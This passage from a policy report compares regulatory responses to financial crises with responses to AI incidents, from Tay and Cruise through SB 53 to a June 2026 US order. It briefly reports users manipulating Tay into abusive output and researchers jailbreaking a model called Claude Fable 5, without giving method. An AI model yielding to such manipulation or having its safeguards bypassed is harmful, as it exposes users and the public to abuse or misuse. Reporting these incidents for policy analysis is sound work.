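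In 1997 the NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials, since the FDA also had to authorise them. Gelsinger's death two years later temporarily revived interest in public review. In 2019, about 20 years after the scandal, the NIH ended the committee's review of gene therapy trials. It also stopped requiring researchers to send it separate reports of adverse events, a duty they had widely neglected in 1999. The NIH said both duplicated the FDA's work. It renamed the committee and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging technologies.

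NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including germs that nobody has modified. The policy would still apply only to institutions that receive NIH money, but it would cover all their research on biohazards, whoever pays for it. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), institutions would have to report possible laboratory infections, any release that could endanger the community, and every incident in a high-containment laboratory, even if it only might have exposed someone. The consultation closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November.

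## Financial crises and the agencies they left behind

Congress left recombinant DNA to guidelines and grant conditions, but after the worst financial failures, legislators have more often created permanent bodies by statute. In one case they did so within five weeks of a company's confession. Four well-known cases from the past 120 years range from the collapse of a single bank in Cologne to a worldwide credit crisis. They are the main evidence in a long debate over whether a crisis is a good time to make law.

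### The panic of 1907

The United States had no central bank in 1907. Congress had allowed the charters of two earlier ones to run out, in 1811 and 1836, so no public body could lend to sound banks during a panic. In October 1907 a group of speculators tried to corner the shares of a copper company and failed, and depositors began withdrawing money from institutions linked to the speculators. On 22 October the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest trust companies in New York, paid out about $8 million in a few hours and then closed. J. P. Morgan, a private banker, had to organise emergency loans for the other trust companies.

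Reformers had already identified the gap. Paul Warburg, a banker who had moved from Hamburg to New York, had published a critique of the American banking system that January. In May 1908, Congress passed a law that let groups of banks issue emergency currency, but only until 1914, and set up a commission to design something better. In 1912 the commission proposed a reserve association that bankers would largely control.

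By then the blame had shifted to Wall Street. A House inquiry in 1912 and 1913 presented its concentration of power as the real danger. The Democrats, who had just won the presidency and the Senate, wanted public control. President Woodrow Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913. It created regional reserve banks under a government-appointed board that could examine member banks.

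The Federal Reserve Act passed more than six years after the Panic of 1907, so it also owes a good deal to the 1912 election. But the panic led Congress to create the National Monetary Commission, and the final Act used much of the commission's technical work. Congress also extended the 1908 emergency currency law by a year, and banks drew on it when war broke out in Europe in August 1914.

### Herstatt Bank, 1974

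Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, lost several times its capital by betting on exchange rates. German supervisors withdrew its licence on the afternoon of 26 June 1974. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. The dollars did not arrive, and banks in several countries became reluctant to pay first in currency trades.

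The German authorities had the power to close Herstatt, but nobody was responsible for the consequences abroad. In October 1974, Franklin National Bank of New York also failed after currency losses. Prompted by both failures, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a permanent committee of bank supervisors at the end of that year in Basel, where the governors already met regularly. It is now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The governors could act within six months of Herstatt's closure partly because they didn't need any legislature's consent.

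The Basel Committee cannot license, inspect or fine a bank, so it is not a standing regime on its own. It has influence because national supervisors turn its standards into binding rules. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of this standard. The fault that had made Herstatt's failure spread took until 2002 to fix, when large banks opened a system that releases both sides of a currency trade at the same time.

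### Enron, WorldCom and the law of 2002

Enron, a Texas energy company, had hidden debts in partnerships it controlled, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. US audit firms reviewed one another's work, and the profession largely disciplined itself. After Enron collapsed, many politicians wanted an independent regulator for auditors, but they disagreed about how strong it should be.

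| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2001 | Enron reports a quarterly loss of $618 million |
| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| 24 April 2002 | The House passes a fairly mild bill from Michael Oxley by 334 votes to 90 |
| May 2002 | Paul Sarbanes postpones a Senate committee vote on a stricter bill because he lacks support |
| 18 June 2002 | The committee approves the Sarbanes bill by 17 votes to 4 |
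| 25 June 2002 | WorldCom, a telecoms company, discloses that it has misstated $3.8 billion of expenses |
| 15 July 2002 | The Senate passes the Sarbanes bill by 97 votes to 0 |
| 25 July 2002 | Both chambers pass the final text, by 423 to 3 and 99 to 0 |
| 30 July 2002 | President George W. Bush signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |

The Senate committee broke its deadlock a week before WorldCom's disclosure, so the usual story that WorldCom rescued a dead bill is only partly right. Opposition shrank after the disclosure. The House had preferred a weaker regulator in April, but three months later only three of its members voted against a law based mainly on the Senate's version. Without WorldCom, some law would probably have passed, but later and in a milder form.

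WorldCom also made Enron harder to dismiss as one company's fraud. Two huge frauds in eight months left little support for letting auditors police themselves, although defenders of the old system could still have blamed Andersen alone. It had audited both companies, and by then it had been convicted of a crime and was close to collapse.

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the PCAOB, which sets standards, inspects their work and can punish them. The Act also required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and, in Section 404(b), required auditors to report on the companies' internal financial controls.

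### The 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG. Congress approved a $700 billion fund for bank rescues within three weeks. Lasting reform took until 21 July 2010, when President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. It set up a council to watch for threats to the whole financial system, gave regulators a way to wind down large firms, and placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision.

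The Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Several agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, and few people thought they had done it well. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a single agency in an article in the summer of 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper on the law's passage, argues that banks and other financial firms wanted different things, which made their opposition to the bureau ineffective. If the industry had been united, a ready proposal and a crisis might not have been enough to create the bureau.

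Parts of the Act had less to do with the crisis. The Volcker rule stopped banks from trading securities on their own account, an activity that had not caused the crash. Congress had asked a commission to explain the crisis, but it reported in January 2011, six months after the law took effect.

| Case | Authority missing | Proposal ready | Main target of blame | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
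| Panic of 1907 | A public lender to banks in a panic | In outline | Speculators, then Wall Street | Federal Reserve | Yes |
| Herstatt, 1974 | Responsibility for banks across borders | Little, but the governors already met | The bank's traders and gaps between supervisors | Basel Committee | Yes, through national rules |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Independent inspection of auditors | Yes, in committee | Executives and auditors | PCAOB and new duties for companies | Yes, with some duties cut back |
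| 2008 crisis | Control of large firms outside banking; one consumer agency | Partly | Banks, lenders and regulators | Dodd-Frank Act | Partly |

### Romano's case against crisis laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Congress legislates at the worst moment, when voters are frightened and expect action but nobody yet knows what went wrong. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that legislators then adopt "off-the-rack solutions" that fit the problem badly, and that the checks and balances in American politics make the resulting laws hard to revise.

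Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, applied this to Sarbanes-Oxley, which required the board committee overseeing a company's audit to consist only of independent directors. Romano found a large body of research showing that independent boards did not improve company performance. Only four studies had examined audit committees and performance, and none found a link. Performance is not the best test of a law against fraud, but Romano concluded that research on false accounts didn't support the requirement either. This is good evidence that Congress adopted some fashionable ideas without checking them. It is much less relevant to the PCAOB, because nobody could have studied the effects of independent auditor inspections before they existed.

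A later paper, Romano's *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), tests the broader theory. It compares the dates of 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010 with those of three crises: the Great Depression, the savings and loan failures of 1984–91, and the crisis of 2007–10. It counts a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten of the 25 laws met that definition.

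By that definition, crisis periods covered 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed an important banking law about once every two years in crisis periods and once every four years at other times. Romano's statistical tests also indicate that the clustering around crises is unlikely to be chance. But most of the laws came in ordinary times, which counts against the claim in Romano's earlier essays that major financial legislation is always driven by crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) rejects that claim, arguing that a wide range of events leads to financial laws and that the coalitions behind them rarely last.

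Romano also counted words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" to measure how much each law restricts banks. Crisis laws averaged 1,220 of these words, and the other laws averaged 339. Crisis laws also had almost three times as many conditional terms, such as "if" and "unless", which Romano uses as a sign of complexity. Length may explain part of the difference, since one very long statute can raise the average of ten laws, and Dodd-Frank is more than 800 pages long. Romano reports that one of the three crises had much less effect on regulation than the other two.

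Such laws might be hard to remove for several reasons. A repeal has to get through the same committees and votes as the original law, and legislators prefer to move on to new subjects. Large companies may also come to value rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that regulation acted as "a bit of a moat around our business". The result is a ratchet like the one Higgs described, in which each crisis adds new rules to those left by the last one.

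Romano does not conclude that the rules are necessarily bad. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) describes the proposed remedy as an expiry date and an automatic review for crisis laws and the regulations under them. Congress would have to reconsider them once it understood the crisis better.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee of Columbia Law School accepts that financial reform follows crashes but draws the opposite lesson. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) explains that investors are numerous and scattered, while financial firms are few, rich and well organised, so the firms win in normal times. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the investors, and for a short time reform is possible. A legislature that waits for calm and better evidence would therefore pass nothing.

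Coffee expects the firms to recover their advantage once the public loses interest. Regulators then write weaker rules, enforcement slackens, and Congress repeals parts of the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If Coffee is right, Romano's expiry dates would be dangerous, because an industry could end a law just by blocking its renewal.

The clearest example in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) is bankers' pay. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in the crisis and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict pay that encouraged reckless risks. They proposed rules in 2011 that largely let each bank's board decide which traders to cover, and drafted new ones in 2016. They adopted neither, and the Trump administration shelved the project. The requirement remained in the statute, but without final rules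 it did not bind any bank.

Coffee concedes that rushed laws can go too far. Section 404(b) was too expensive for small companies, and both the PCAOB and Congress soon relaxed it. Coffee argues this shows that legislators usually correct such mistakes quickly, which contradicts Romano's view that the mistakes stay in place. Coffee also notes that Europe reformed more slowly after 2008 but had not undone its reforms, perhaps because no single party or leader can take control of the European Union's institutions.

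### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, freeing about two dozen banks from it. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply tougher rules to banks above $100 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low but warned that the new one might be too high. The mortgage lender Countrywide, one of the main culprits of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the old threshold and the new one.

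Five years later another bank in that range, Silicon Valley Bank, failed. It had about $209 billion in assets, many of them long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They then guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had seen problems and acted too slowly, and that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 law had weakened supervision. The old rules might not have prevented the failure, because the official 2022 stress tests assumed that interest rates would fall and so would probably have missed the danger.

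Congress passed no major reform in response. A Senate committee voted 21 to 2 to let regulators recover pay from the executives of failed banks, but the bill went no further in that Congress. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks. The banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve announced a much milder version.

This is a problem for Romano's theory that Congress always responds to a financial crisis. A defender could say that three bank failures in two months were not the kind of crisis Romano studied. But if a crisis counts only when it is severe enough to make Congress act, the theory cannot be proved wrong. The failures are also a problem for Coffee's account, because they did not give reformers the opening he associates with crises. This may be because the guarantee left few angry depositors. Regulators also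 already had most of the authority they needed.

### The consumer bureau and the audit regulator since 2025

Both new agencies nearly disappeared in 2025. In February the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, ordered its staff to stop nearly all work. Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half in July, and the administration tried to halt its funding altogether. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) describes the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity devoted to undoing earlier work.

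The courts stopped the administration from going further. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that in June judges blocked an immediate cut of about two-thirds of the bureau's workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the cut at around half of the remaining staff and adds that the judges left the plan for a lower court to review. In July that court froze the job cuts until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, under an agreement between the bureau and its union (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). By late September three judges had ruled against the attempt to cut off the bureau's funding (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

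The bureau's future now depends heavily on who runs it. In September, a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to back Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau, for the job. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that Democrats object that Johnson is too close to the industry. The administration has said Johnson would decide whether to revive the mass firings.

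The PCAOB came closer to being abolished. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have eliminated it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in such a bill, and it was dropped. The SEC's chairman then replaced the PCAOB's leadership.

Under its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB set out to overhaul its inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). It proposed dropping some of its 2024 quality control rules, including one that required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced that it would close the office that represented investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

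Not all the changes reduce oversight. In November the PCAOB created five units to investigate misconduct in particular areas (Prickett (2026), *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It has also approved a plan running to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025. The PCAOB now looks likely to survive as a smaller and probably gentler regulator.

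Romano's theory better explains why the agencies still exist, and Coffee's better explains what they do. Both agencies still have their statutes, as expected if clear deregulation is as rare as Hail and colleagues found. But Romano's main measure, a count of restrictive words, would miss most of what has happened since 2018. Raising a threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion removes no "shall" from the law, and a rulebook stays the same length when its agency is idle. Romano says the steady growth of banking regulations contradicts Coffee's curve, but that is true only if the number of restrictive words tracks how strictly officials apply them.

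Coffee's explanation is weaker than the prediction. He describes industry lobbyists working quietly after the public has lost interest, but the White House attacked the CFPB openly. Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency in 2018 and 2025, and that seems to have mattered at least as much as the passing of time. Coffee himself uses unified control of government to explain why Europe is different.

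The history before 1914 supports both scholars on expiry dates. The emergency currency law of 1908 had a time limit and a commission to plan its replacement, much as Romano recommends, and a better law followed. But the time limits on the first two central banks' charters had left the country without a central bank for more than 70 years. The Federal Reserve banks also began with 20-year charters, which Congress made permanent in 1927. If Congress had waited, the charters would have come up for renewal in the early 1930s, when thousands of banks were failing and many people blamed the Federal Reserve.

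### How far finance transfers

Most of these events were larger than anything this report calls an incident. *Key Implications of the Dodd-Frank Act for Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Seligman, 2011) describes 2008 as an emergency in housing and credit markets, followed by the collapse of several leading banks and insurers. Millions of people lost jobs or homes. An AI lab's discovery of a dangerous jailbreak is not comparable, so we can't predict how Congress would respond to it from how quickly it rescued banks in 2008.

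Single-firm failures are a better comparison, and they had weaker or slower effects. Herstatt led to a committee without binding powers. Enron had produced a mild House bill and a stricter Senate bill that had only just left committee when WorldCom disclosed its fraud. The stricter version became law only after that disclosure. Silicon Valley Bank led to almost no new law. This fits the pattern in aviation, where the 1958 law followed a series of collisions.

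The way financial rules eroded may be a better guide to AI regulation than the way they began. The people who benefit from AI safety rules are as scattered as bank depositors, and the companies are few and rich, which is the situation Coffee describes. Labs might resist a rule less if it also kept out competitors, as Blankfein's remark suggests. In either case, the details to watch after an AI law passes are the size threshold for coverage, the regulator's budget and the choice of its director, because changes in each of these have weakened financial regulation while the statutes stayed in force.

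## AI controversies from 2016 to early 2026 and the rules that followed

No AI failure between 2016 and early 2026 did damage on the scale of a banking crisis or the Grand Canyon collision, but the outcomes varied widely. One chatbot only embarrassed its maker, a death in Arizona changed no federal law, and a crash that the victim survived helped end a company's business. A few scandals led to new rules, and two of the most important AI laws were not prompted by any disaster.

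### Tay and the death in Tempe

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users worked together to make it produce racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. No legislature responded. Nobody had a bill ready, the messages offended people but didn't injure anyone, and most people could blame the users or one company's poor planning.

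On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB listed the driver's inattention first among the causes, and also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests, and prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

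Congress was already considering bills on self-driving cars when Herzberg died. The House had passed one in September 2017 and a Senate committee had approved another a month later, both mainly meant to let companies put more driverless cars on the road. Some Democratic senators had been blocking the Senate bill on safety grounds before her death, and it expired at the end of 2018. Her death probably hardened their opposition. If so, its main effect in Congress was to help stop a permissive law, which left the country with no federal law on self-driving cars. In 2019 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to require safety assessments from companies testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

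### The federal crash-reporting order

Three years after the Tempe crash, the federal government imposed a compulsory measure without needing a new statute. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) records that NHTSA served an order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, requiring them to report certain crashes within 24 hours. The order covered automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. By then NHTSA was investigating a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance and a new administration had taken office, so Tempe was at most one influence among several.

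NHTSA has since amended the order three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must report within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if an airbag inflated, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. The order no longer has a one-day deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). Crashes of automated driving systems that only damage property go into a monthly report, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. The duty to report starts when a company hears an allegation of a crash, even if it has not verified the facts, and penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

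This is a standing regime because it binds companies that have never had a crash, but the duty lasts three years from the amendment's issue on 24 April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that NHTSA planned to propose a rule making the order permanent. In March 2026, NHTSA was seeking approval to keep collecting reports under the order for another three years.

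### What Cruise told regulators

Two years after the order took effect, it applied to the best-documented disclosure failure in the AI industry. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) largely owned, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise to operate around the clock throughout the city (Fortune, 2024).

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

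Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and filed the firm's report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm represented both GM and Cruise, and that it wrote almost nothing about GM's part in the affair.

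In the first news stories, reporters blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct this, and showed reporters a clip that ended before the dragging. At 3:45 am the company's director of systems integrity told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved again after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

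| Agency | What it saw on 3 October | What Cruise left out | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that stopped before the dragging | The dragging, in the meeting and in two written reports | 3 October, after the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: the full video with glitches, or one that ended at the first stop | Any spoken mention of the dragging | 13 October |
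| CPUC | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and a CPUC analyst denies this | The dragging, on the phone and in a later written answer | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Nothing important; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Cruise showed it on 3 October |

The plan could work if the video played properly and someone asked the right question, as the city meeting showed. It failed badly in the NHTSA meeting, where participants agreed that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. They were probably discussing the rescue, but no one from Cruise explained that the car had already done this.

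The DMV asked for a nine-camera recording on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed the department a six-camera version without the angles that best captured the dragging. An official objected that this was not the video the department had seen before, and again asked for the nine-camera version. The objection supports Cruise's claim that it had played the full video on 3 October, but it isn't evidence that officials saw the end.

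Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse, because a bad internet connection could not excuse the omission. NHTSA's form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and senior staff reviewed it without adding it. The paralegal filed the ten-day report without legal review, stating that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging only in its 30-day report, after GM pressed it to do so.

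Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's openness with city officials supports that view. But the firm also recorded second-hand accounts of employees who were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion, although it is weaker evidence than a jury's verdict because it was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid prosecution if it complied with the terms for three years.

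### The cost of the crash and the cost of the omission

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet could not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise had hindered its work by not mentioning the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere within days. The chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

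Fortune (2024) reported the settlement with the injured woman, and Carrier Management (2024) reported the state fine. The cost breakdown below also includes the federal penalties.

| Consequence | Size | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8–12 million | Crash |
| Recall to change the software | 950 vehicles | Crash |
| CPUC penalty | $112,500 | Omission |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra oversight | Omission |
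| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | Omission |
| Permit suspension | No driverless service in California | Both |
| End of the robotaxi business | Nearly $10 billion spent since 2016 | Unclear |

The CPUC calculated Cruise's penalty by the day. Cruise had offered $75,000, but according to CPUC records, a judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days before it gave the commission the full details. Cruise eventually paid that amount, $112,500. It also had to pay $2 million in federal penalties for inaccurate paperwork, although its incomplete one-day report concealed little from NHTSA in practice because the agency already had the full video.

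The fines totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the settlement. The suspension cost the most, and the two reasons for it are hard to separate because the DMV learned of the dragging and of Cruise's silence at the same time. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but it had not examined whether the cars were safe, so it could not weigh the DMV's safety concern. Cruise had a software remedy by early November, so a candid company might have faced a recall and a fairly short suspension. Before the DMV would consider restoring the permits, it also wanted to know why Cruise had not shared complete information at the start. That suggests the omission made the suspension longer, even if it was not the only cause.

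GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. In a statement carried in ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*, GM blamed growing competition and the time and money the business still needed. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reports that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service in its home city while rivals kept operating. But GM might have left such an expensive business anyway, so it would be wrong to blame the loss of its investment on a few missing sentences.

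The case led to no new regulator, because three agencies already had the authority to act. In 2024 California passed a law that lets police issue notices to driverless-car companies for traffic violations, but it addressed a gap in traffic enforcement, not disclosure. After Uber's car killed someone in Tempe, the company resumed testing within the year. Cruise shut down even though the woman in San Francisco survived. California's permit system and Cruise's silence explain this difference better than the severity of the harm does.

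### A benefits scandal and a privacy order

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over more than a decade and made many of them repay large sums. From 2013, it chose whom to investigate partly by using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

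The new coalition's agreement of December 2021 promised a supervisor for algorithms, partly because of the scandal. In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority opened a department to coordinate oversight of algorithms, but the department received no new powers to license systems or fine their users. It could also address only part of the problem, because the inquiry had put much of the blame on a harsh benefits law and on the officials and judges who applied it.

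At the end of March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It also objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy notices, added an age check and restored the service on 28 April. Meanwhile, European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. The Italian authority existed before the leak and used powers that European privacy law had granted years earlier. Its order ended once OpenAI had made the changes.

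### Chatbots and sexualised images

California's companion chatbot law is more closely connected to particular deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the California bill in January 2025. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and legislative analyses of it discuss her son's case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, a few weeks before the final votes. Raine's death did not prompt the bill, which had already been introduced, but the lawsuit made it harder to oppose.

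Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind children that they are talking to a machine, and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. Injured users can sue, but no official can inspect a chatbot before release. The deaths ensured that there would be a law but did not determine how strict it was. Legislators had removed an early clause against features that use unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, and on the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

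At the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Gomez and colleagues put the peak at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. In their test, an escalation system caught the case only by counting the images together, because each one looked moderately serious alone.

The European Commission opened an investigation in January under its existing law on online platforms, but the lasting rule came through changes to the EU's AI Act. The Commission had proposed these changes in November 2025, before the images spread, mainly to simplify and delay the Act's requirements. The proposal did not ban "nudification" apps. The European Parliament and national governments added a ban during the following months, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. This closely resembles 1937, when an unfinished bill was already before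 Congress and lawmakers added the missing clause after the elixir deaths. The European bill was partly meant to loosen regulation, so an incident can apparently lead to a new prohibition even when the political mood favours fewer rules.

### Laws without a triggering disaster

The AI Act is the main counter-example. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before becoming president of the Commission. A consultation paper followed in February 2020, and the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal's explanatory memorandum cites that promise, requests from Parliament and national governments, and public consultation, but no accident. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 later pushed legislators towards stricter rules for general-purpose models, but that was a successful product launch, not a safety incident. Members of the European Parliament cited the Dutch scandal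 when arguing for stronger safeguards. The scandal may have affected particular clauses, but it can't explain von der Leyen's promise, which she made before most Europeans had heard of it.

No single disaster led California to pass SB 53 either. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on frontier models, but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. That month he asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

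Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence for policy should include predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already occurred. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. They accept that early rules may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but say that a government that waits for proof may be too late to prevent the damage. They favour measures that produce better evidence, such as public information about models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. They took no position on any bill. The findings in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, draw on their work. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents.

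SB 53 grew out of a vetoed bill, followed by an expert report and then a milder bill. That sequence is better evidence of what led to the law than the controversies that came before it, since some AI controversy will precede any AI law. Years of smaller controversies may still have contributed by making legislators familiar with AI's risks.

Some of the evidence in that expert report came from the labs. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. They also cite Anthropic's admission that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and Google's notice that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. None of these disclosures described an accident. By disclosing what their models can do, labs may therefore help bring about regulation before anything goes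 wrong, though the California law to which these disclosures contributed was milder than the bill the governor had vetoed.

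## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted on a report about one AI model within about a day, whereas the labs' disclosures had influenced California's law over many months. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic said it knew of no harm from the jailbreak, so the incident was at most a near miss. The government's order still led Anthropic to shut off the model for every user. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

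### The executive order came first

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could cause serious damage if misused. It offered the model only to selected technology and security firms, to look for flaws in their own software. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the announcement led to meetings between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior White House officials, which resulted in an executive order on advanced AI.

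The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could release it to other partners, and the signed order cut the limit to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

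On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and help choose the first outside users. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code security, would use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which were covered. The order also created a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. It stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

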